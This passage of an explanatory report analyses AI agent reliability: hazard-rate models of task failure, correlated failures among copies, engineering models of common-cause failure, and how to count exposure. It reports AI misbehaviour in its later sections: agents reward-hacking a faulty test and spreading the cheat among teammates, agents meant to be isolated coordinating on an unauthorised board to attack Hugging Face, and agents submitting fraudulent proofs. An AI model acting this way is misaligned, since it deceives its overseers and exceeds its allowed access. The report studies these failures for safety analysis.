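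The model has only one number to fit for each agent, so an agent's 50% horizon determines its 80% horizon. Three periods with an 80% chance of success each give a 0.8³ = 51% chance of overall success, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise.

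The constant-hazard model did not fit people as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve may mix people of different ability.

### Hamilton's Weibull curves

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the hazard change:

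chance of success on a task of length t = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ).

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve in time, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is proportional to tᵏ⁻¹, so it is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. If k is 0.6, the hazard drops by 24% each time t doubles.

Every AI model had a shape below 1. The leading models were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their shapes were no closer to the human value. Within weeks, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard was probably not constant, and put the typical shape for AI models at about 0.6.

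The shape matters most at high reliability. If T is the 50% time horizon, the longest task that an agent completes with probability p is

T × (ln p ÷ ln 0.5)^(1/k).

The table applies the formula to agents with a 50% time horizon of 10 hours.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 28 min |
| Longest task with 90% success | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 3.7 min |
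| Longest task with 99% success | 8.7 min | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Chance of success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

An employer who needs 99% reliability could give the agent tasks of nearly nine minutes if the hazard is constant, but only half a minute if it falls with a shape parameter of 0.6. Beyond the 50% horizon, the agent with the falling hazard does better. The figure of 0.4 seconds extrapolates far beyond the data, since hardly any task takes a person 0.4 seconds.

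The same shape would make it misleading to pool hours across copies of an agent. If an agent's hazard over its running time followed a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, 1,000 copies running for 1,000 hours each would have about 16 times as many expected failures as one copy running for a million hours (1,000 to the power 0.4).

METR has too little data to determine the ends of the curve. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with the logistic curve that METR uses, and each fit better for seven models. In March 2026, METR tested about a dozen curves by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull and logistic curves did about equally well, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every agent did best. Yet according to Ord, the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on the logistic one. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000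 tasks to tell such curves apart at failure rates around 0.01%.

A fitted curve also lets results on short tasks change the estimates for long ones, though the two may have little to do with each other. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. When METR altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell even though the altered results were strictly better, because removing the easy failures let the formula fit a steeper curve.

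Human time may not be a good measure of exposure. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard tasks were for AI models and found almost no increase in difficulty between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Under a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds on 95% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on 46% of 30-minute tasks, because the longer tasks contain 15 times the exposure.

### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

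Each task in METR's data has only one length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Because it doesn't show how the failure rate changes from the first hour of a single task to the tenth, the curve could have another explanation.

Suppose that, at every task length, half of tasks are hard for an agent, with a constant hazard of 1 per human-hour, and half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.05.

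| Length of task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall | Apparent hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.53 |
| 1 hour | 37% | 95% | 66% | 0.31 |
| 2 hours | 14% | 90% | 52% | 0.17 |
| 4 hours | 2% | 82% | 42% | 0.07 |
| 8 hours | 0.03% | 67% | 34% | 0.05 |

An analyst who saw only the overall success rates would conclude that the hazard falls tenfold as a task goes on, although it stays constant within each task. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy group, so the apparent hazard approaches that group's hazard. Mixed road types distort the crash rates of low-mileage drivers in a similar way.

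Ord had pointed out this possibility in a footnote in 2025, before Hamilton's fits. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) works out how much it undermines those fits. In Zhao's model, each task's difficulty multiplies a hazard whose shape, k, is the same for all tasks. If the curve across tasks is a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, the shape within tasks can be 0.6 or any higher number. The hazard within a task therefore can't fall faster than the fit suggests, but it could fall more slowly, stay constant or rise. When Zhao simulated tasks of mixed difficulty, each with a constant hazard, the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53.

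The slope of METR's logistic curve plays the same role. If the slope is at most 1, the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a mixture of constant hazards can reproduce the curve exactly. If the slope is above 1, then under the model the hazard within tasks must be rising.

Zhao's argument doesn't change the practical forecast. An agent given random tasks from the same collection has the same success rate whether the hazard falls during a task or the tasks vary in difficulty, so 99% reliability is just as hard to reach. But the explanation affects how an operator can respond. If tasks vary in difficulty, the operator can look for the hard ones and give them to somebody else. If the hazard falls during a task, a run that has got through its first hours is worth continuing. If the hazard rises, the operator may do better to split the work and start afresh.

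### What repeated runs add

METR usually has an agent attempt each task about eight times, and how often those attempts agree provides information that the curve does not. In the mixture above, an agent succeeds on 66% of one-hour tasks, and the chance that two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed is 52%, the average of 0.37² and 0.95². That chance would be 0.66² = 44% if all one-hour tasks were equally hard and the falling curve came from a hazard that falls within each task. It would be 66% if the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others.

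The 52% is also the success rate for a single attempt at a two-hour task, because with a constant hazard, doing a task twice is as risky as doing one twice as long. Zhao proves more generally that the chance of succeeding in both of two attempts at a task of length t equals the chance of succeeding in one attempt at a task of length 2^(1/k) × t, where k is the shape parameter. The factor 2^(1/k) is 2 for a constant hazard (k = 1), 3.2 for k = 0.6 and 1.4 for k = 2. An analyst can therefore estimate k by comparing the task lengths at which the one-attempt and two-attempt curves reach the same success rate.

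Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent and had succeeded at the predicted rates, the figure would have been about 60%. So tasks of the same length seem to differ a great deal in difficulty.

The estimate of k assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, apart from sharing its difficulty. A server fault that ruined all eight attempts at a task would make tasks seem to differ more in difficulty than they do, which would raise the estimate. The estimate also assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, which was true by construction in the two-group example but may not be true of METR's tasks.

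Reading k as a description of what happens during a task also requires assuming that the start of a long task is as easy as the same work would be on its own. Zhao calls this the *prefix assumption*. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of two-hour tasks. It may complete the first hour of a two-hour task 90% of the time and run into trouble in the second, or it may struggle with the longer task from the start. Both explanations give the same final results. Zhao proves that if those results are compatible with the prefix assumption, as they normally are when success falls with task length, no analysis of them can determine which explanation is correct.

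### Four experiments on the start of a long task

Zhao tested the assumption with a task in which every calculation has a known answer. The model receives a starting number and two lists of numbers. It multiplies the starting number by the first entry of one list and adds the first entry of the other, then repeats this with the result and the next entries. A problem with 24 calculations is the first half of one with 48, so a program can check whether the model gets the shared calculations right in both.

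The four preregistered experiments used two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Each had 100 new problems, with eight attempts at every length. The table shows how much less often a model got all the shared calculations right when they were part of the longer problem. One experiment included this comparison at two settings for the randomness of the model's output.

| Experiment | Model | Calculations | Drop in success, percentage points (95% interval) |
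|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, more random output | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

The prefix assumption, that a task's total length doesn't affect how often its first steps are done correctly, failed every time it was tested. In the pilot, 697 of 800 attempts got the first 24 calculations right when the task had only 24, but 573 of 800 did when it had 48.

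Qwen3-8B's extra errors on the longer problem came mostly near the end of the 24 calculations that both lengths shared. With the recommended settings, of the attempts with no earlier error, 1.8% went wrong in calculations 19 to 24 when the problem ended there, compared with 13.4% when it went on to 48. Most of the drop in success came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. Success fell by 11.5 points when Zhao supplied the longer lists but still asked for only 24 results, and asking for all 48 made little further difference.

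The longer lists accounted for about half of gpt-oss-20b's drop, and the request for more results accounted for much of the rest. The model gave no readable answer in 69 of its 800 attempts at the longest problems, and Zhao counted those attempts as failures. Even if all 69 had got the shared calculations right, the drop would be at least 22.8 points.

The experiments also measured the hazard within a single attempt, which requires no prefix assumption. If risk does not build up faster in the second half of a problem than in the first, the chance of getting all 48 calculations right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the average chance of getting all 48 right was 49.5 percentage points below that minimum, so the hazard grew during at least some problems, the opposite of what the Weibull fits had seemed to show. The shortfall for gpt-oss-20b was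 smaller, at 13.2 points over 96 calculations.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B calculations 25 to 48 as a new problem, with the correct intermediate result, its failure rates returned to about what they were on a short problem. Two copies doing 24 calculations each would therefore make fewer mistakes than one copy doing 48, provided that something checks the result the first copy passes to the second.

This is good evidence that the prefix assumption can fail, though it comes from one artificial kind of arithmetic and two fairly small models. Zhao did not register the experimental plans externally, so the only evidence that they came before the results is Zhao's own dated records. Nobody has run the same test on software tasks like METR's, where a longer task may or may not begin with a longer prompt.

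### METR's data again

Zhao also applied the repeated-run method to two overlapping releases of METR's results, with 170 and 228 tasks. In the main analyses, no model had an interval for k entirely below 1, so the method detected no falling hazards. This is weak evidence that hazards do not fall, because many of the intervals were wide.

For the most capable models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the estimates mostly pointed to a rising hazard.

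| Attempts and tasks used | Older release: models with k clearly above 1 | Newer release: models with k clearly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of attempts | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs launched at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Comparing attempts launched at different times guards against a shared fault such as a server failure. Under that check, the result holds up well in the older release and less well in the newer one. The newer release no longer shows it when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times, perhaps partly because fewer tasks give wider intervals. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate of k from all pairs is about 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4, but the interval from attempts launched at different times just includes 1.

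Even a shape k clearly above 1 could have two explanations. The agent's hazard may rise as it works, for instance because its errors compound, or tasks that take people longer may be disproportionately harder for agents from the first minute, which would violate the prefix assumption. Zhao's arithmetic experiments show that estimates from final results can overstate the shape. In the replication with recommended settings, final results gave a shape of 7.5, but the same method applied within attempts gave 4.2. If estimates from METR's tasks have a similar bias, the true shape could be 1 or less.

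Ord and Hamilton's claim that hazards decline within a task therefore has little support left, but a constant or rising hazard isn't established either. The half-life is still a useful approximation near the 50% horizon, but it is a poor basis for extrapolating to 99% reliability or to thousands of hours of continuous running.

### Catastrophes may follow another pattern

All these results concern ordinary failures, such as code that doesn't pass its tests or an error in a multi-step calculation. None of them measures how often an agent causes a catastrophe, and there are reasons to expect catastrophes to follow a different pattern.

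Agents can recover from many ordinary errors. If an agent writes a faulty function, then notices and fixes the mistake, METR's scoring program still records a success. Good error correction may partly explain why people do relatively well on long tasks. But it can't restore the only copy of a database after an agent has deleted it, so an agent whose task failures become rarer as it works may still have a constant hazard of doing something irreversible.

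The opportunity for failure can also change during a run. If an agent starts by reading files and gets permission to alter them only later, its early hours contain almost no exposure to the worst failures. A stuck agent may also try riskier methods than one making progress. The hazard of catastrophe could then rise while the rate of ordinary mistakes stays the same.

There is also far too little data to estimate very low failure rates. METR has about 1,800 attempts per agent, from eight attempts at each of 228 tasks. Even if an agent succeeded in every attempt, and the attempts were independent, this would show with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below about 1 in 600. An analyst who extends such a curve to one failure in a million is relying almost entirely on the choice of formula.

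### Tests that would settle the question

For task failures, Zhao proposes that evaluators build benchmark tasks of different lengths that begin with the same work, and record at fixed checkpoints whether each attempt is still correct. Running some of the same problems at two lengths would test the prefix assumption directly. Evaluators who already repeat benchmark runs could do this with little extra effort.

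METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks add data at the far end of the curve, but to see how the hazard changes within a task, researchers must also record when attempts go wrong. Checkpoints for this are harder to define in open-ended work.

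Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent can take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. Over 84,540 runs, the agents took the small reward 17.6% of the time on average, including 6.2% at the first step. Among runs that continued past the first step, the average hazard over the other 19 works out at about 0.7% per step, a ninth of the hazard at the first.

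The falling hazard looks like a sign of early faults, but it could also come from combining eight models and 64 versions of the instructions. Some models tended to give in early, so the runs that lasted longer came disproportionately from models less likely to give in. An analyst would have to compare runs of the same model with the same instructions to find out whether the hazard falls for any one agent.

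A developer who wants to pool hours across copies could test whether the failure rate is constant by splitting the same total exposure at random between many short runs and a few long ones, on the same kinds of work and over the same dates. If the long runs have the same failure rate per hour, pooling is justified up to that length. The timing of failures within the long runs is a further check. In a 1,000-hour run with few failures, 10% of them should fall in the first 100 hours if the hazard is constant, 25% if it has a Weibull shape of 0.6, and 1% if the shape is 2. About 50 failures would usually be enough to tell 10% from 25%.

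Nobody can collect 50 catastrophes to make the comparison. A developer can instead record when in a run lesser events occur that could have led to a catastrophe, such as blocked attempts to delete data or to exceed the agent's permissions, and check whether their rate changes with running time. This is informative only to the extent that the lesser events predict catastrophes. A developer who cannot establish that link would do better to keep deployed runs no longer than the runs it has tested.

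## Do parallel copies fail independently?

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each copy fails with probability 10⁻⁴ a day. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a day, because expected counts add up whether or not the failures are independent.

If 1,000 copies each fail on one day in 10,000, and they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Many failures on the same day are almost impossible. At the other extreme, every failure comes from one shared cause, such as a faulty update, that takes down all 1,000 copies together. Each copy still fails on one day in 10,000, so the chance of any failure on a given day is only 0.01%.

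| Failures on one day that add up to a catastrophe | Daily chance if copies are independent | Daily chance with one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.47% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.015% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.0004% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.01% |

Dependence between copies lowers the risk of catastrophe where one failure is enough to cause it and raises the risk where many copies must fail at once. With these numbers, the effect reverses between three and four failures. An agent that could erase a hospital's records by itself belongs at the top of the table. Robot taxis belong near the bottom if they would have to stop all over a city to block its ambulances. Copies that check each other's work also belong near the bottom, since an error gets through only if all of them miss it.

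Dependence also reduces what a developer can learn from running many copies. If 1,000 independent copies run for 30 days without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ a day. If the only danger is a shared cause that occurs on certain days, the same test gives only 30 chances to observe it. The developer would then need 30,000 days without a failure, or 82 years, to have the same confidence in that limit.

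### Common-cause models in engineering

Engineers have studied this problem for decades because they rely on backup components to keep systems safe. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that redundancy can fail to protect a system when several components fail from one shared cause. They credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on these failures since a US reactor study in 1975. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, groups components that are likely to fail from the same causes, usually because they share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings. Copies of one AI model would form such a group, and they would also have identical parameters.

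The simplest method is the *beta-factor model*. It splits a component's failure rate λ into βλ from shared causes and (1 − β)λ from causes that affect one component at a time. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group, according to PTC's software manual *Beta Factor Model*. According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, IEC 61508 gives β as 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment such as valves and sensors.

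Even a small β limits how much spare parts help. Suppose a plant needs one working pump, and each pump is unavailable 1% of the time.

| Pumps installed | Chance that all are out, if independent | Chance that all are out, with β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.059% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.050% |

If the pumps fail independently, adding a third cuts the risk by a factor of 100. With a β of 5%, it cuts the risk by only about 15%, because shared causes disable all the pumps 0.05% of the time, however many there are.

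With a β of 10%, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 agents fails on a given day would be 8.6%, only slightly less than if they failed independently. But all 1,000 would fail together about once in 270 years, whereas independent copies would practically never all fail at once.

The standard's ranges describe hardware, so they are a poor guide to copies of a model. Pumps of the same type wear out separately, but copies of a model share the same flaws from the start. Whether the copies fail together depends on whether they meet the same trigger at the same time. For example, a poisoned web page harms only the copies that read it.

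Other models let a shared cause disable part of a group. In the binomial failure rate model, shocks occur occasionally, and each component has a fixed probability of failing in a shock. The table applies this idea to the 1,000 agents. Each copy's failure rate is held at 10⁻⁴ a day, so shocks that affect more copies must be rarer.

| Average share of copies that fail in a shock | Chance of a shock per day | At least 1 failure | At least 10 failures | At least 500 failures |
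|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

If ten simultaneous failures are enough to cause a catastrophe, the most dangerous of these shocks is the one that affects only 1% of the copies, because it happens most often.

In this model, the share of copies that fail in a shock almost exactly equals the correlation between the failures of any two copies. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a single correlation to describe agents built on the same model, with 0 for independent errors and values near 1 for "near-perfect groupthink". A developer who tested two copies side by side would probably never notice a correlation of 0.01, but in a fleet of 1,000 it makes the variance of the daily number of failures about 11 times what it would be if the copies were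 independent.

An operator can therefore look for dependence in the fleet's daily failure totals. Catastrophes are too rare for this, but minor failures may be common enough. Failures also rise on busy days, so the operator has to adjust for workload first.

### Why a larger fleet does not dilute a shared risk

Banks can survive many small losses because separate losses tend to average out. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) ask whether failures also average out across AI agents built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity.

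In this model, each agent's harm has a private part and a shared part. The private parts are independent and average 0.15 units per episode. Each episode also has a 3% chance of a shared shock that adds 1 unit to every agent's harm. The expected harm per agent is therefore 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18 units per episode.

Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by *expected shortfall*, here the average harm over the worst 5% of episodes. In a very large fleet the private parts average out, so every episode without a shock costs about 0.15 per agent and every episode with one costs about 1.15. The worst 5% of episodes consist of the 3% with a shock and another 2% without. Three-fifths of them include the shock, so the expected shortfall is

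0.15 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.75.

In a simulation of 2,048 agents, the expected shortfall was 0.752, and adding more agents would not bring it below 0.75. Without the shared shock, it would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

This result assumes that the shock affects the average agent as strongly in a large fleet as in a small one, that shocks occur in no more than 5% of episodes, and that the private harms are independent and follow the same distribution, with finite variance. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, and Nagaraj and Lee credit the underlying idea to older models of credit risk. They chose all their numbers for illustration and call calibration "the central open problem". Their model is a good reason not to count on fleet size for protection, but it doesn't estimate how large the shared risk is in practice.

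An operator can reduce the risk by exposing fewer agents to the same shock. Suppose a bad update raises the chance that an agent takes some irreversible action from 1% to 50%. With the same 3% chance of a shock, an average of 30% of agents take the action in the worst 5% of episodes. If the operator gives each update to a tenth of the fleet first and catches the fault there, that average falls to about 4%. Reviewing the agents' actions afterwards doesn't help in this model, where the review comes too late.

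### Measured correlations between errors

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports how often agents built on language models fail together. Its main experiment had 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on mistral-small-24b, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. If two agents failed independently, each on 20% of missions, both would fail on only 11% of the missions where at least one failed.

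Some of this overlap could come from hard missions or bad handoffs, which would affect any pair of agents. To isolate the effect of sharing a model, the researchers replaced one agent's model with a different one. This significantly weakened the association between failures in all six comparisons, so sharing a model contributes to the overlap. Choosing the replacement from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

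Whether such dependence raises or lowers the failure rate depends on how the agents work together. Suppose each of two agents fails on 10% of jobs. If a job needs both to succeed, 19% of jobs fail when the agents are independent and 10% fail when they always fail together. If one agent is a backup for the other, those rates are 1% and 10%. Operators who assume independence will therefore put too much trust in backups that run on the same model.

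Without the assumption that failures are independent, the guaranteed success rate can fall to zero. If four agents are each 75% reliable, each could fail on a different quarter of the jobs, leaving no job on which all four succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better guarantee by measuring how often particular agents fail on the same job and then finding the worst pattern of failures consistent with those measurements. On one set of four-stage data, adding more such measurements raised the guaranteed success rate from 25% to 41%.

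Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026), in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as independence would predict. The study used two conventional classifiers rather than language models. A random forest and a nearest-neighbour method rated the severity of possible attacks in 82,332 records of network traffic. One was wrong 19.3% of the time and the other 19.7%, so both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases if their errors were independent. In fact, both were wrong in 13.4%. The two classifiers used different methods but learned from the same data and the same 30 features, which probably explains much of the overlap.

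The ratio of 3.53 should not be applied to rare failures, because the maximum possible ratio depends on how common the failures are. With errors as common as these, the ratio could not have exceeded about 5, its value if every error of the better program had coincided with an error of the other. For two agents that each fail once in 10,000 days, it could be as high as 10,000. The same problem affects the factor c, which Mobileye's researchers used to account for dependence between a car's cameras, radar and lidar.

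McDonnell and colleagues also show that disagreement between programs doesn't reveal every error. Before a human reviewed the doubtful cases, their full system made 1,793 dangerous errors, meaning it rated records as less severe than they were. The two classifiers had agreed in 90.6% of these. The share is this high partly because the system took the more severe rating whenever the classifiers disagreed, which removed most of the other dangerous errors. An operator who looked only at disagreements would still have missed 1,625 dangerous errors.

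### When one copy's failure makes others more likely

Copies can also affect each other directly. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "monoculture collapse", in which similar models share a weakness, from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors. A shared weakness can cause simultaneous failures even if the agents never communicate, whereas conformity bias requires contact and makes each copy's failure rate depend on what the others do.

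Nagaraj and Lee model the spread of a failure, such as a security breach, like an epidemic. The *branching ratio* is the average number of other agents linked to each one, multiplied by the chance that a compromised agent infects a given neighbour. Below a ratio of 1, an outbreak dies out after reaching a few agents. Above 1, it can take off and reach a large share S of the fleet, where

S = 1 − exp(−branching ratio × S).

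This gives 31% of the fleet at a ratio of 1.2, 64% at 1.6 and 80% at 2. In this model S is also the chance that a single compromised agent starts such an outbreak. The formula assumes a very large fleet with random links, one random starting point, and the same independent chance of transmission along every link. Real agents often cluster around a shared tool or a coordinator, so the figures are a rough guide.

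Contagion raises the expected number of failures, whereas a shared cause that leaves each copy's failure rate fixed does not. Suppose each of the 1,000 copies fails with probability 10⁻⁴ a day when it runs alone, and every outbreak ends within a day. With a branching ratio of 0.8, each initial failure leads to about five in total, so the expected count rises from 0.1 to 0.5 a day. With a ratio of 2, it rises to about 60. The developer can still add up the copies' expected failures, but only by using each copy's failure rate in the fleet instead of the rate measured in isolation.

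Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that the two rates can differer greatly. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it broke its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test. This violation is far less serious than a catastrophe, but it is clear and researchers can count it.

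With the OpenAI model that Vaid used most, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the agents faced the same faulty test, so the test alone can't explain the difference.

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record, and the one they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. Agents may have learned from the record how to pass the test as well as what the system would accept.

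Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent to always cheat and another 64 to work honestly. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

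The planted cheater's six neighbours made up only about 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose, so some of the early cheating must have started elsewhere. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. The spread also had limits, since none of the agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

Models differed widely in Vaid's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so its branching ratio in this setting would be close to zero. Vaid tested only one kind of task and planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results show that cheating can spread quickly once it begins, but not how often it would begin in ordinary use.

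Similar behaviour has spread outside controlled experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Developers who assumed the agents would act independently could not have predicted this from tests of single agents.

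The 700 were 58% of the agents on the board but at most a few percent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The agents on the board were not a random sample either. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to influence. So 58% isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that contact would draw in an average agent.

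Agents can influence each other without exchanging messages. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team of agents working on mathematical proofs. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

### What diversity and separation can achieve

If failures coincide because copies share a model, using several models should make them coincide less often, as it did for Bhardwaj and colleagues. Nagaraj and Lee add that an exploit written for one model may not work on another, which lowers the branching ratio. An operator can also divide a fleet into groups that cannot reach each other. With a branching ratio of 2 inside each group, an outbreak that starts in one place reaches at most about 80% of an undivided fleet, 20% of a fleet in four groups and 5% of a fleet in 16.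 An attacker who can break into every group separately can exceed these limits.

Warnings can slow the spread of cheating where agents have to communicate. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and two cut it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the record contained an accepted cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated after one warning. Fresh sessions may help too. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on their next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%).

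Different models can fail together if they rely on the same information. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) consider a risky change to a computer system that needs at least three votes from five reviewers. If three of them read the same outdated sensor data, that one fault is enough to get a dangerous change approved, even if every reviewer runs on a different model. He and Yu prove that adding reviewers while still requiring only three votes cannot fix this. They recommend counting separate sources of evidence instead of reviewers, which requires the operator to know where each reviewer's information comes from. Their case rests on proofs and simulations.

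Nagaraj and Lee identify another limit, which applies even if agents share no model and face no shared shock. Each agent's harm may still rise with the average harm of the others. If agents pass on a fraction λ of that average, the fleet's harm is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). A constant λ raises the average without causing large swings in a big fleet. But if λ rises when conditions are bad, perhaps because agents under time pressure defer more to each other, the whole fleet gets worse at once despite its diversity.

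With λ at 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 in the worst 3% of episodes, the expected harm is 0.173 per agent and the expected shortfall is 0.292. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ a conjecture that no experiment has tested. They cite one experiment in which language models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, against 46% to 51% for finance professionals, so deference may be low to begin with.

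Separating agents' networks is also not enough if the agents can still persuade each other. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, technical links have a branching ratio of 0.8 and persuasion has one of 0.4. Spread through either route alone would die out, but the combined ratio is 1.2, enough for an outbreak that reaches 31% of the fleet. This assumes that an agent persuaded to misbehave can also pass on the technical breach. If it can only persuade others, neither route causes an outbreak.

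Even when different models fail independently, splitting copies among them can increase the risk of a catastrophe that needs relatively few failures. Suppose the 1,000 copies are split equally among ten models, and each model has a 10⁻⁴ chance per day of a fault that disables all 100 of its copies. The chance that at least 100 copies fail on a given day is then 0.1%, ten times as high as when all 1,000 ran on one model. The chance that at least 500 fail drops from 0.01% to practically zero, because five models would have to fail on the same day. Using ten models is therefore safer for an operator who could survive losing 100 copies but not 500. If losing 100 would already be catastrophic, a single model is safer, provided all ten are equally reliable.

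## Can the exposure of deployed AI agents be counted?

Airlines log flight hours and robotaxi companies log miles. There is no comparable public record for AI agents, so outsiders mostly have lists of things that went wrong. Suppose newspapers report 50 databases deleted by agents in one year and 100 in the next. Agents may have done more work in the second year, or become more dangerous. Reporters may also have taken more interest, in which case the true number of deletions may not have changed.

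Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate these three influences. Their argument adds a reporting term to the road-safety equation, crashes = rate × exposure:

recorded incidents = exposure × failures per unit of exposure × share of failures that someone records.

To get a failure rate from a list of incidents, an analyst needs the exposure and the share recorded, and usually has neither.

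Exposure also determines what a rate measures, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in the section "The Denominator Defines the Question" of *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. Their main example is the US rule that requires companies to report crashes of automated cars, where the counts depend partly on how much and where each company's cars drive. They want evaluators to choose the exposure when deciding what to compare, instead of adding it afterwards as a correction, and they extend the point to other AI systems.

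### What incident databases leave out

An incident database does not record the runs in which nothing went wrong. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe a catalogue of 487 agent-related events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. They state that none of its counts estimates how often agents fail.

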